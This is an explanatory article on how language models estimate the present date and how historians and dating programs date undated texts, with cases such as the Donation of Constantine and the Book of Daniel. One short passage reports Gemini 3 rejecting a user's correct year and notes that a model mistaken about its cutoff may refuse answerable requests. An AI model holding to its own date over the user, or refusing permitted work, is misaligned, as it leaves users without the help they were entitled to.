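# How language models date a text and estimate the present date

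## The two dating problems and why a model has no clock

A language model, the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, may be asked when an unsigned, undated text was written, or what year it is now. Historians and archivists have long answered the first question from clues inside the document, and computer scientists who build programs to do this call it document dating. A phone can answer the second question because it contains a clock, but a language model has no clock. It has only what it learned from its training text, which stopped at some point in the past, and the text it is processing when it answers.

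The two problems overlap. A model can begin estimating the present date much as it would date a document, by looking for the latest event in its training data. The date of that event is the earliest possible date for the present (historians would call it a *terminus post quem*). Unlike someone dating a document, the model must then estimate how much time has passed since that event, which its training data cannot record.

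### How a developer makes a model

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, the developer runs a huge amount of text through the network and adjusts the weights so that it gets better at predicting each next word. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) largely studies OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. OLMo 2's pre-training uses a large general collection of web text, then a smaller, better-quality selection.

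Most of this text carries no reliable date. A web page may have been written in 2009, edited in 2015 and collected by a crawler in 2023, but usually only its words go into training. Many of those words depend on the missing date for their meaning. *It's High Time* (Piryani, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025), a survey of programs that answer questions about time, gives the example of a document on Barack Obama's climate policy. To interpret its "today" and "next week", a reader has to know that it was published on August 4, 2015. A training set contains a huge number of uses of "today", spread over decades, and none of them refers to the day on which somebody will be using the model.

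Pre-training produces a base model, which can continue a text but has not been specifically trained to answer questions. Next, in supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on example prompts paired with good answers. Other rounds of adjustment usually follow, and everything after pre-training is called post-training.

Then the developer releases the model, and people use it for months or years with its weights fixed. Talking to it does not change them. Anthropic's standing instructions for Claude Opus 4, published on its *System Prompts* page, had the model tell dissatisfied users that it "cannot retain or learn from the current conversation". Web searches and notes on earlier chats add text to the model's input without changing its weights, though they can make a product look as though it learns. If the developer trains the model further, the result is in effect a new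 model with a new end date.

### Next-word probability and perplexity

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which may be a whole word or a piece of one. OLMo 2 models, for example, split 2002 into "200" and "2". After "In 1960 there", a typical model puts most of the probability on "was" and "were". After "In 2040 there", the probability moves to "is", "are" and "will". Van Adrichem and colleagues built one of their tests on this prompt, because the year at which the tense switches is a clue to the year the model treats as the present.

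The same probabilities give a measure of how well a whole text fits what a model has learned. It is called perplexity, and it expresses how surprised the model is by the text: lower means more expected. To calculate it, multiply together the probabilities that the model gave to the words that actually came, then take the result to the power of minus one over the number of words:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

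Suppose a text begins "That evening she sent a telegram". After "That evening she", a model trained on old newspapers might give "sent" a probability of 1/2, "a" 1/4 and "telegram" 1/8. The product is 1/64, and the perplexity of those three words is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model's uncertainty is equal to that of an even choice among four words. A model trained on recent chat messages might give the same probabilities for the first two words but only 1/1,000 for "telegram". The product would then fall to 1/8,000 and the perplexity would rise to 20.

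The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why perplexity is useful for dating. A text tends to have lower perplexity when the model was trained on a lot of writing from the same period. Researchers can use this pattern to date a text, or use texts of known date to find where a model's knowledge ends. The measure is indirect, because an obscure subject or bad spelling can also raise a text's perplexity.

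### Four dates that people confuse

Suppose that on March 10, 2027 someone gives an undated letter from 1962 to Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists June 2026 as the end of that model's training data and September 1, 2026 as its release date. Four dates are then in play:

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| The author writes the letter | 1962 |
| The training data end | June 2026 |
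| Anthropic releases the model | September 1, 2026 |
| The model answers | March 10, 2027 |

Only the first and the last answer this section's two questions: when someone wrote a text and what the date is now.

 The two in between are facts about the model, and they are easy to mistake for the present.

A model's release date is a poor guide to what it knows. Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November 2026, but Anthropic's *Models overview* lists the same June 2026 data cutoff for it as for Fable 5.1. The release date also doesn't show when the model is answering. Anthropic says that it will not retire Fable 5.1 before September 1, 2027, so some conversations with it will take place more than a year after its data ends. The gap can be much longer for older models. In June 2026, Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* still listed Claude Opus 3, whose data ended almost three years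 earlier, in August 2023.

A model can have more than one published cutoff date. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the same help page gives July 2025 as the end of the training data, while Anthropic elsewhere gives February 2025 as the "reliable" cutoff, the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and dependable. Both can be true, since the training data may include only a little text about its last few months. The cutoff found by testing a model's knowledge can also differ from the one its developer declares.

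### Why dated facts do not give the date

Even a model that could date every election and earthquake up to its training cutoff could not deduce today's date from them, partly because the list stops too early, but also for other reasons.

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), the philosopher John Perry described a professor who wants to be on time for a department meeting and correctly believes that it begins at noon. At noon he is sitting motionless in his office, then suddenly he gets up and goes. His belief that the meeting starts at noon cannot explain the change, because he had held it all along. He got up because he came to believe that the meeting starts *now*.

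"Now" and "I" are indexicals, words whose reference depends on who uses them, when and where. Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and rearranged the sack only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". Replacing "I" with his name does not remove the need for an indexical, since "John Perry is making a mess" explains his stopping only if he also believes "I am John Perry". Likewise, the professor's belief that the meeting starts at noon explains his leaving only if he also believes that it is now noon.

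Perry also imagined two lost campers who trust the same guidebook but disagree about where they are. They could give the same answers on a true-false exam made up of sentences from the guidebook. They would disagree only about sentences such as "This is Gilmore Lake".

The campers' case applies almost unchanged to language models. If the same model runs on identical prompts in September 2026 and again in August 2027, both runs can correctly say that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989. But if both say that it is now 2026, only the first is right. The weights are identical in both runs, so they cannot supply the correct current year in both.

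A later cutoff would narrow the guess without removing the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) describes David Lewis's example of two gods who know every fact about their world but not which of the two they are. Similarly, an almanac that ran to the year 2100 would list every day without marking today.

People mostly close this gap without noticing. Perry observes that as time passes, a person goes from thinking "the meeting will begin" to "the meeting is beginning" to "the meeting has begun", and prepares, moves or apologises accordingly. Rip Van Winkle doesn't make this adjustment during his twenty years asleep, so he wakes up believing that he is a young man. A model with fixed weights is in a similar position at the start of every conversation.

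Cappelen and Dever reject Perry's larger conclusion about belief, arguing in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013) that indexicals are not essential in the way he supposed. Perry answered them in a later book, *Revisiting the Essential Indexical*. *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical* argues that his answer also applies to others who deny that indexicals are essential. The dating problem requires only a small part of Perry's theory, the point that a list of dated events does not entail which date is the present one. The two runs of the same model are enough to establish that.

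### Where the present date has to come from

The model must therefore get the present date from its context, the text available to it as it answers, or estimate it. The date usually comes from the system prompt, text that the developer places before the conversation. Anthropic's 2025 system prompt for Claude Opus 4 had a line for the current date, which the app filled in. In the same prompt, Anthropic told Claude to answer "the way a highly informed individual in January 2025 would" when talking to someone from that later date. This fairly describes a model's position and distinguishes the date its knowledge ends from the present date.

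These prompts covered Claude's website and mobile apps but not the API, which programmers use to build the model into their own software. The same model can therefore have the date in one product but not in another, depending on whether a programmer included it.

Giving a model the current date does not give it knowledge of events after its training cutoff. Anthropic puts the reliable cutoff of Claude Opus 5 at May 2026. Its system prompt, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted in August, includes a notice that the company suspended access to two models on June 12 and restored it on July 1, and that Claude knows about these events "only from this notice".

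Without such help, models make errors in ordinary use. A model that assumes the year is 2024 may add "2024" to a web search for current tax rules and return rules that no longer apply. Models also commonly name former officeholders as current ones. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public media organisations assessed more than 3,000 answers from four AI assistants and found major accuracy problems, such as invented or outdated information, in a fifth of them. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as pope after he had died and Leo XIV had replaced him, according to RTHK's *AI not a reliable source of news, study finds* (2025). The German broadcaster DW, which took part in the study, received an answer naming Olaf Scholz as chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken over.

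A model can also err by keeping to its own date, as Google's Gemini 3 did when it rejected the correct year from a user. Van Adrichem and colleagues note that a model may refuse a request it could have met if it is wrong about where its data end.

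## How historians and archivists date an undated document

In the Middle Ages people judged a document largely by where it was kept, so a forger could make a false charter credible by depositing it in a church or public archive. Forgery was common, and some forgers only wanted written proof of rights that their monastery already had. In the seventeenth century the Jesuit Daniel van Papenbroek cast doubt on supposedly ancient charters from the Abbey of Saint-Denis. The Benedictine monk Jean Mabillon responded with *De re diplomatica* (1681), a treatise on how to test old documents. It founded diplomatics, the study of documentary form, meaning the set phrases, titles, dating clauses, signatures and seals that an office used when it issued a document.

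Historians usually begin by asking which parts of the text belong together. They then look for the earliest and latest possible dates, and narrow the range by comparing the document with others of known date. Next, they search for anachronisms, things that did not exist at the document's supposed date. They should end with a range of dates and state how confident they are in it.

### Wording, copies and insertions

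A text may have been composed centuries before the surviving copy was made. The handwriting and parchment are evidence of the copy's date. Palaeographers, who study old handwriting, compare the copy's letter shapes with those in dated manuscripts, but this method is less exact than their published dates can suggest. For the Dead Sea Scrolls, the ancient Jewish manuscripts from caves near Qumran, the standard scheme assigns some scripts to periods of only 30 years. In *New Radiocarbon Analysis of the Dead Sea Scrolls*, Nongbri (2025) objects that some Egyptian scribes worked for longer than that, and calls a range of about a century more sensible.

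Radiocarbon dating gives an independent check, though it dates the death of the animal that supplied the skin. In *Dating ancient manuscripts using radiocarbon and AI-based writing style analysis*, Popović, Dhali and colleagues (2025) trained a program called Enoch on the handwriting of 24 radiocarbon-dated scrolls. Its estimates differed from the radiocarbon dates by about 30 years on average. Enoch uses only the shapes of the ink strokes, so it can estimate when a scribe copied a biblical book, but not when an author composed it.

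A single copy can also contain writing from several dates. Many copies of Gratian's *Decretum*, a twelfth-century collection of church law, include the Donation of Constantine, a decree in which a fourth-century emperor gives the pope the western half of the Roman Empire. In 1440 the Italian scholar Lorenzo Valla argued that someone had added the decree to Gratian's book (*The treatise of Lorenzo Valla on the Donation of Constantine*, translated 1922). It was missing from the oldest copies, interrupted the surrounding text and contradicted other passages, which are the usual signs of an insertion.

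The Tertullian Project's *The Donation of Constantine*, which reviews Valla's arguments one by one, accepts this argument but adds that it does not prove the decree false. An editor can insert an old text into a newer book. The date of the insertion gives only the latest possible date for the passage, and the passage does not indicate when the rest of the book was written.

### The earliest and latest possible dates

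The latest datable thing the author shows knowledge of sets the text's earliest possible date, or *terminus post quem* ("limit after which"). Archaeologists apply the same rule to graves. If a grave contains coins from 1588 and 1595, the burial took place in 1595 or later, and finding more coins from the 1580s would not change that. The rule depends on the author's knowledge rather than the period the text describes, so a history of the Napoleonic Wars that makes a passing comparison to the trenches of 1916 cannot have been written before 1916.

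Writers also mention events they expect to happen, which complicates the rule, but a mistaken expectation can date a text more closely than a correct fact. For example, the Olympic committee chose Tokyo in 1936 to host the 1940 Olympics, and Japan gave up the games in 1938. A letter whose writer is looking forward to the Tokyo games was therefore probably written between those years.

The *terminus ante quem* ("limit before which") is the latest possible date. Evidence for it must come from outside the text, such as from a dated copy, a quotation in another author's work, a library catalogue or, if the document is a letter, a reply to it. This evidence may date only part of the document. If a writer quotes two sentences of a chronicle in 1300, those sentences existed by then, but the next chapter may have been written later.

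The last event mentioned in a text does not set the text's latest possible date. A letter written in 1950 about a family quarrel may mention no public events after 1935.

### Form, vocabulary and anachronism

The two limits may be a century apart, and diplomatics is most useful for narrowing the gap. An office that issues many documents develops habits, and the habits change as rulers and clerks come and go. Historians of the papacy compare opening formulas, titles, the way of giving the date, witnesses, seals and methods of folding, and sometimes even the rhythm of the sentences. They look for the period in which securely dated documents from the same office share the same combination. (For medieval charters, researchers have also turned this comparison into statistics.)

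Each type of clue has its own weakness:

| Clue | What it can establish | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reference to a datable event or office-holder | An earliest date, often to the year | A later hand added it, or the writer was looking ahead |
| Official formula or title | An office and the period in which it used that form | A forger copied an old document, or clerks kept an outdated form |
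| Spelling and vocabulary | A likely period, usually decades wide | Older writers keep old habits; copyists modernise |
| Handwriting and material | The approximate date of the copy | The composition may be much older |
| Outside quotation or catalogue entry | A latest date | It may concern a different version |
| Silence about an event | Usually very little | Most writers leave out most events |

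Vocabulary needs particular care because dictionaries record the earliest known use of a word, and people usually say a word for some time before it appears in a surviving text. If a document uses a word ten years before the dictionary's first recorded use, the dictionary may just be incomplete, but a gap of four centuries needs another explanation.

A large anachronism is strong evidence of forgery, since a single mistake can expose a forger. But a copyist may have introduced it by replacing an obsolete title with a familiar one. A copyist's change is a reasonable explanation if the sentence works just as well without the suspicious word, but forgery is much more likely if the whole purpose of the document depends on it. Finding no anachronisms doesn't show that a document is genuine, because a careful forger, or the author of a short and general text, may leave none.

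### Why silence is weak evidence

An argument from silence dates a document to before an event because the author does not mention it. Its strength depends on how likely the author was to mention the event if it had already happened. Suppose 95 of every 100 private letters from August 1969 do not mention the Moon landing of July 20. The probability of no mention is then 0.95 for a letter from August and 1 for a letter from June, so the absence of a mention barely favours June.

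The argument is stronger when the event affected the writer's subject and interests. If only 5 in 100 letters between space engineers that August left out the landing, such a letter would be twenty times as likely to omit it in June as in August. Historians can rarely measure these frequencies, but they can check how often comparable events appear in other letters by the same writer or of the same kind.

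### Valla and the Donation of Constantine

The Donation is written as a decree by Constantine the Great, Roman emperor from 306 to 337. In it he says that Sylvester, bishop of Rome, baptised him and cured him of leprosy. In return he gives Sylvester and all later popes the Lateran palace, the imperial crown and robes, and control of Rome, Italy and the western provinces, and says he will move his government to the East. Almost everyone accepted the decree as genuine from the ninth century to the fifteenth, and at least ten popes cited it.

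Valla had a political reason to attack the Donation of Constantine, since his employer, King Alfonso of Aragon, was in conflict with the pope over Italian territory. Christopher Coleman, who translated Valla's treatise, says Nicholas of Cusa had made some of the same arguments about seven years earlier. But Coleman credits Valla with being the first to use changes in the meaning of words effectively as historical evidence.

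One such word was "satraps". The decree lists them among Constantine's officials, ahead of the Senate, but Valla had never read of a Roman satrap. According to The Tertullian Project, the title was not used for high officials at Rome until the mid-eighth century. That fits a forgery from about then, although a defender of the decree could still argue that a copyist had corrupted this one word.

The same defence is much harder to make for Constantinople. The decree, supposedly issued only days after the emperor's baptism, gives the pope authority over four great bishoprics, including Constantinople. The city was still Byzantium then and had no such rank. Later in the decree, Constantine announces that he will build a city there and name it after himself. Valla, who quoted a proverb that liars need good memories, could therefore show the contradiction from the document itself.

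He also objected to the crown, which the forger described as gold and jewels, like a medieval king's, whereas a Roman diadem was a band of cloth. The dating clause contains the sort of error that diplomatics is well suited to finding. Romans identified a year by its two consuls, but the decree pairs Constantine's fourth consulship, in 315, with that of Gallicanus, who was consul in 317.

Valla's historical argument began with the fact that no historian of the period recorded the gift. The Bibliothek der Kirchenväter, an online library of early Christian writing, preserves the objection that the early popes did not mention it either, although doing so would have helped them greatly. This is close to the best case for an argument from silence, because the event was enormous and the people who left it out had every reason to mention it.

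Valla also backed his argument from silence with positive evidence. Mints continued to strike coins for Constantine and his successors, and Valla knew of none for a pope who ruled the West. He also cited Eutropius, a historian who served under the emperor Julian a generation after Constantine. Eutropius wrote that Rome had never surrendered any territory until the next emperor, Jovian, gave land to Persia. He could hardly have written that if Constantine had already given away half the empire.

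The Tertullian Project points out that Valla quoted a forged letter as evidence that Constantine had made his gifts to an earlier pope. Comparing a document with others works only if those others have been dated correctly.

Proving that the decree did not come from the fourth century did not establish when it was written. Valla could not easily date it because he used the shortened version in the *Decretum*. Boba (1990), in *La Donatio Constantini e L'oratio del Valla a Confronto*, explains that the Donation is the final part of a longer medieval text, the *Constitutum Constantini*. Later scholars compared the full version with dated papal letters. They found several expressions typical of the papal writing office under Stephen II (752–757) and especially Paul I (757–767), and one passage that closely resembles a letter of Paul's from 757. The decree can be no later than about 847–853, when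 a collection of church law included it. Coleman judged Paul's reign the most probable date within that interval.

Fried (2007), in *Donation of Constantine and Constitutum Constantini*, asks whether an anonymous forger's language can settle the date of the forgery, and prefers a ninth-century origin in the Frankish kingdom. A forger with a file of Paul's letters could have copied their style seventy years later. The language would then date the letters but give only an earliest date for the forgery. The case for the 760s is good, but weaker than the overwhelming evidence against a fourth-century date.

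### The Book of Daniel

The main character of the biblical Book of Daniel is a Jewish exile in Babylon in the sixth century BC who has visions of the future. Chapter 11 describes the wars between the Greek kings of Egypt and Syria after Alexander the Great, including royal marriages, invasions and betrayals that historians can match to known events. It is most detailed about Antiochus IV Epiphanes, who ruled Syria from 175 to 164 BC. He invaded Egypt, withdrew when a Roman envoy ordered him to, and desecrated the Temple in Jerusalem in 167 BC.

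From verse 40, the text no longer matches events. The king sweeps through Egypt again, then turns back and dies after camping between the sea and the holy mountain, which most readers take to mean near Jerusalem. Antiochus died in Persia in 164 BC. Because the text "predicts" the desecration accurately but gets the king's death wrong, most scholars conclude that this part was written after the desecration and before news of his death arrived. They therefore date the completed book to around 167–164 BC.

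Describing the king's death wrongly is much better evidence than omitting it would have been. An author who left it out might have had no interest in it, but one who described a different death presumably did not know about the real one. Researchers look for the end of a language model's knowledge in a similar way, by finding the period in which its answers begin to fail.

The philosopher Porphyry made the basic argument in the late third century AD. The authorities later burned his work, and passages survive as *Comments on the book of Daniel* only because the Christian scholar Jerome quoted them to refute them. Porphyry held that the account was true history up to the time of Antiochus and fiction after it. He put the break slightly later than most modern scholars do because he tried to match even the last verses of chapter 11 to the king's final campaign and death in the East. Where exactly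 the account stops being accurate therefore depends partly on how one reads those verses.

Porphyry also argued that the whole book was written in Greek, because a pair of puns on the names of trees works in Greek but not in Hebrew. In the preface published as *Jerome on the Authorship of Daniel*, Jerome answered that the puns come from the story of Susanna, which is missing from the Hebrew text. Porphyry had taken evidence from what was probably an addition and applied it to the rest of the book. His conclusion about the visions could still be right, because it rested on other passages.

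Defenders of an early date believe that Daniel really received the visions, and many date the book to about 530 BC. Their main objection to the usual date is that it assumes nobody can foretell the future. If God revealed the events to Daniel, an accurate account of 167 BC could have been written earlier. PaleoJudaica (2025), a blog on ancient Judaism, quotes the scholar Christopher Rollston as saying that these chapters cannot be earlier than 167 BC because they refer to the desecration. The blog replies, correctly as a point of logic, that references to supposedly future events do not prove this.

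Aubrey Buster and John Walton, in a commentary reproduced in Scriptural Mormonism's *Aubrey E. Buster and John H. Walton on Evidence for a Sixth-Century* (2026), agree that some critics have simply assumed that prophecy is impossible. They believe in inspired prediction but still doubt the early date. They would start with evidence in the text about when and why someone wrote it, including whether its author meant the visions as predictions.

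For a reader who accepts prophecy, the accurate verses fit either date, so the dating depends on the inaccurate ones. A prophet who foresaw the king's quarrel with his nephew should also have been able to foresee where the king would die. Jerome answered that these verses concern the Antichrist, a figure of the last days, and so have not failed. He preferred this reading from verse 21 onward. Modern defenders have a harder task if they accept that verse 21 introduces Antiochus, as Associates for Biblical Research does in *Dead Sea Scroll 4Q114 and the Date of Daniel*. They then need the subject to change somewhere before verse 40, although the author introduces no new king there. Some point to the phrase "the time of the end" as the marker. This is possible, but a reader would probably not suspect a change of subject without already knowing how Antiochus died.

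Copies of Daniel found at Qumran go back to the late second century BC, and some defenders of an earlier date doubt that a book from the 160s could have become authoritative so quickly. Buster and Walton reply that the manuscripts show only that the book is older than the copies, which both sides accept.

A newer dispute concerns 4Q114, a scroll containing parts of the last chapters of Daniel. Popović and colleagues radiocarbon-dated it to 230–160 BC, a range that includes the usual date of composition, 167–164 BC. Associates for Biblical Research argue that this range rules out a book written after Antiochus IV died in 164 BC, and emphasise that its midpoint is 195 BC. But the usual argument is that the book was written before news of his death arrived, and the midpoint of a radiocarbon range is not necessarily the most likely year.

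The measurement is also weaker evidence for the later date than it first appears. An article quoted by PaleoJudaica (2025) gives two possible ranges for the scroll, 355–285 BC and 230–160 BC. When a measurement allowed two ranges, Popović's team used knowledge of the handwriting to choose between them. If the earlier range were correct, these chapters could not have been written in the second century BC.

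### Turning clues into probabilities

Historians often state their confidence in words such as "probably" or "not much later than". Bayes' rule, a formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, lets them work it out in numbers. It starts from a prior, the probability of each date before looking at the clues. Multiply this by the likelihood, the probability of finding such clues in a document of that date. Then divide by the total for all the dates, so that the results add up to 100%. The result is called the posterior:

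P(decade | clues) = P(decade) × P(clues | decade) ÷ total over all decades

This example uses an invented English letter that must come from the 1920s, 1930s, 1940s or 1950s. Its writer spells "to-day" with a hyphen, listens to "the wireless" and has seen "a talkie", a film with sound. The likelihoods below, also invented, are the share of letters from each decade that would contain each clue. All four decades have the same prior.

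| Decade | "to-day" | "the wireless" | "a talkie" | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920s | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0040 | 8.6% |
| 1930s | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.0360 | 77.6% |
| 1940s | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.0060 | 12.9% |
| 1950s | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.0004 | 0.9% |

The products add up to 0.0464, so the probability that the letter dates from the 1930s is 0.0360 / 0.0464, or 77.6%. None of the clues is strong evidence alone. The hyphen favours the 1920s, and the wireless is equally likely in the 1930s and 1940s. A historian could report that the letter probably dates from the 1930s and, with about 90% confidence, from between 1930 and 1949.

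The prior can also change the estimate. Suppose the letter comes from a family whose son was away in the army, and that 60% of their dated letters are from the 1940s, 20% from the 1930s and 10% from each of the other decades. With this prior, the probability that the letter is from the 1930s falls to 64%, and the probability that it is from the 1940s rises to 32%.

Multiplying the likelihoods also assumes that the clues are independent within each decade. That is doubtful here, because someone who writes about films may also be more likely to write about radio programmes. Treating two related clues as independent evidence makes the answer look more certain than it should.

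Now suppose the only surviving version is a typed copy with one more sentence, "The neighbours have bought a television." Television sets were very rare in British homes before the 1950s, so the likelihood of this sentence differs greatly between decades. The next table gives the posterior if the historian treats the sentence as part of the original letter, and then if the historian allows that the typist may have added it.

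| Decade | Before the sentence | Likelihood of the sentence | Taken as original | Allowing for an addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920s | 8.6% | 0.0001 | 0.3% | 7.6% |
| 1930s | 77.6% | 0.001 | 24.6% | 71.0% |
| 1940s | 12.9% | 0.005 | 20.5% | 13.9% |
| 1950s | 0.9% | 0.2 | 54.6% | 7.5% |

Taken at face value, one sentence outweighs the other three clues and makes the 1950s the most likely decade. But if a daughter added that sentence when she typed up her mother's letter in 1955, the answer is wrong even though the arithmetic is correct.

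The last column is a rough correction that assumes a one-in-ten chance that the typist added something and a one-in-five chance that such an addition would concern television. The new likelihood for each decade is 0.9 times the old one, plus 0.02 (one tenth of one fifth). For the 1930s it rises from 0.001 to 0.0209, because the typist could have added the sentence to a letter from that decade. This small doubt about the typist is enough to bring the probability of the 1930s back up to 71%.

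To find out whether the typist added the sentence, a historian would look for the handwritten original or a second copy without it, and would check whether anything else in the letter depends on the neighbours and their television.

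## Building a program that dates texts

A historian can weigh three or four clues by hand, as with the letter about the wireless and the talkie. A document-dating program does much the same with every word of a text, using likelihoods it gets by counting words in thousands of texts of known date. Its builder has to decide how finely to divide time, which clues the program may use, what kind of model should combine them, and whether it should give a single date or a probability for each possible date.

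### Dividing time into bins

Most dating programs divide the timeline into periods, called bins, and choose the most likely bin for each text. Narrow bins allow a more precise answer, but each one contains fewer training texts, so a word's frequency in a bin may reflect the habits of a few authors. Wide bins limit precision even when the program chooses the right one. If it reports the midpoint of a 50-year bin, and the true dates are spread evenly across the bin, its answer will be off by 12.5 years on average and by as much as 25.

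In the simplest design, the bins are also unrelated labels. If the program puts a text from 1889 in the 1890s, it gets the same penalty during training as if it had chosen the 1990s.

A program learns to estimate whichever kind of date its training texts are labelled with. In *Dating Texts without Explicit Temporal Cues*, Kumar, Lease and colleagues (2012) trained a program on about 224,000 Wikipedia biographies of people who lived between 3800 BC and AD 2010, and labelled each biography with its subject's lifetime. With 25-year bins, Abraham Lincoln's biography (1809–1865) counted towards three of them. They also deleted dates and numbers, so the program had to rely on other words. Since the Wikipedia articles were all written recently, the program could learn which people, places and objects belong to a period, but very little about how people wrote at the time.

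The program still dated English short stories published between 1798 and 2008 with a mean error of 20 years, probably because most of the writers set their stories close to their own time. It would probably date a new novel about Lincoln's cabinet to the 1860s, because it estimates the period a text describes rather than when the text was written.

### Counting words

In *Temporal Language Models for the Disclosure of Historical Text* (2005), de Jong, Rode and Hiemstra proposed a method simple enough to do by hand. The program first counts how often each word occurs in each period and in the whole collection, ignoring word order. It then scores an undated text against each period, using a normalised log-likelihood ratio:

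score(text, period) = Σ P(w | text) × log [P(w | period) ÷ P(w | collection)]

The sum covers each distinct word in the text once. P(w | text) is the fraction of the text's words that are w, and the other two terms are the same fraction for the period and for the whole collection. A word that is more common in the period than in the whole collection raises the score, and a less common word lowers it. The program chooses the period with the highest score.

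For example, a program might have to decide whether the six-word text "The wireless announced the miners' strike" dates from the 1920s or the 1980s. Britain had famous miners' strikes in both decades. The table uses natural logarithms and invented counts per million words, from a collection with equal amounts of text from each decade.

| Word | Share of text | 1920s count | 1980s count | Whole collection | Adds to 1920s | Adds to 1980s |
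|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 2/6 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 0 | 0 |
| wireless | 1/6 | 90 | 10 | 50 | +0.098 | −0.268 |
| announced | 1/6 | 120 | 80 | 100 | +0.030 | −0.037 |
| miners' | 1/6 | 40 | 60 | 50 | −0.037 | +0.030 |
| strike | 1/6 | 80 | 120 | 100 | −0.037 | +0.030 |
| **Score** | | | | | **+0.054** | **−0.245** |

For "wireless" in the 1920s, the ratio is 90 ÷ 50 = 1.8, and one sixth of log 1.8 is 0.098. The 1920s have the highest score, but without "wireless" the 1980s would score higher.

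The collection's frequencies cancel out when the program compares two periods, so the program ranks periods in the same order as Bayes' rule would with equal priors and independent words. The scores here differ by 0.299. Multiplying that by the text's six words gives about 1.79, the natural logarithm of 6, so the text is six times as likely under the 1920s counts as under the 1980s counts. The period ranked first is also the one whose word counts give the text the lowest perplexity.

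If a word never appears in a period's training texts, its estimated probability there is zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A single missing word, such as "wireless" in the 1980s texts, would therefore rule out the decade. The usual remedy is smoothing, which gives every word at least a small probability in every period. One version adds 90% of the word's frequency in the period to 10% of its frequency in the whole collection. If "wireless" had 90 uses per million words in the 1920s and none in the 1980s, its smoothed 1980s frequency would be 4.5 per million. The word would then lower the 1980s score by 0.384, a heavy penalty that other words could still outweigh.

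In *Improving Temporal Language Models For Determining Time of Non-Timestamped Documents*, Kanhabua and Nørvåg gave extra weight to words concentrated in a few periods, such as "tsunami" in news from 2004 and 2005. Their weight runs from 0, for a word spread evenly over all periods, to 1, for a word found in only one. In the example above, "wireless" would get 0.53 and "miners'" 0.03. This weighting makes the answer depend even more on a few striking words, and it did not improve results in a later experiment with news articles.

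### Comparing whole texts

Most English charters issued between 1066 and 1307 are undated, according to *Dating medieval English charters* (2013), which discusses three statistical methods for dating them. The work is part of the DEEDS project (Documents of Essex England Data Set), whose researchers estimated dates from the set phrases that charters repeat.

*Using statistical smoothing to date medieval manuscripts* (2008) describes a method that needs no bins. The method compares an undated charter with every dated one by their shingles, which are short runs of consecutive words. The common opening "sciant presentes et futuri" ("let those present and to come know") contains three two-word shingles: "sciant presentes", "presentes et" and "et futuri". A standard measure of resemblance is the number of distinct shingles that two charters share, divided by the number of distinct shingles in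 the two combined.

The program then takes an average of the known dates, giving more weight to charters that resemble the undated one:

estimated date = Σ (weight × known date) ÷ Σ weight

If the closest charters date from 1210, 1230 and 1290 and have weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the estimate is their weighted average, 1226. A setting called the bandwidth controls how quickly the weight falls as the resemblance decreases. If it is too narrow, the estimate depends on only two or three charters, and if it is too wide, every estimate moves towards the average date of the collection. A weighted average cannot fall outside the range of the known dates, so a charter older than all the dated ones will always be dated too late.

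Many of the charters survive as entries in a book of deeds that the Hospitallers, a religious order, compiled in 1442. If the copyist modernised their phrases, the charters will look more recent than they are.

In *Temporal Text Ranking and Automatic Dating of Texts*, Niculae, Zampieri and colleagues (2014) treated dating as a problem of ordering texts. They trained a program on pairs of texts to predict which is older, then used the ordering to place an undated text among dated ones. The method can use documents whose order an archivist knows even if their years are uncertain, but it still needs some reliable dates because an order doesn't give the number of years between texts.

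### Years, tense and events

Word counting misses some of the best evidence in a text. *Labeling Documents with Timestamps* (Chambers, 2012) gives the example of a newspaper article about a fund-raiser at the American Museum of Natural History. Most of the article's words would fit many years, but it mentions a new planetarium that "does not officially open until February 2000". A reader can infer that the article was written before then, and it is from 1999. A program that only counts words treats "2000" the same after "until" as after "since".

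Chambers combined two programs. One uses the words, names and grammar of the whole article to give each year a probability. The other takes each year mentioned in the article and estimates whether it comes before, after or in the year of writing, from clues such as the tense of the nearest verb. For training, Chambers replaced the years with a placeholder, so that "in the year 2000" and "in the year 2003" became two examples of the same pattern. The final probability is a weighted average, with 35% from the first program and 65% from the second:

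P(year | text) = 0.35 × P₁(year | text) + 0.65 × P₂(year | text)

Suppose the second program gives an 80% probability that 2000 comes after the year of writing, 15% that it is the same year and 5% that it comes before. Each candidate year gets the probability that matches it, and the program scales the results so that they add up to 100%. With invented figures for the first program and only four possible years, the result is:

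| Year | Whole article | "until February 2000" | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 10% | 44.4% | 32.4% |
| 1999 | 38% | 44.4% | 42.2% |
| 2000 | 10% | 8.3% | 8.9% |
| 2001 | 42% | 2.8% | 16.5% |

The phrase about the planetarium changes the answer from 2001 to 1999. Multiplying the two columns, as in Bayes' rule, gives a more decisive result, with 72% for 1999 and 5% for 2001. Averaging makes less use of a clear phrase like this one, but it also prevents a single misclassified phrase from ruling out the correct year.

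Chambers's combined program identified the exact year for 53.4% of New York Times articles from ten years, compared with 24.1% for the method of de Jong and colleagues. Random guessing would have been right for 10%.

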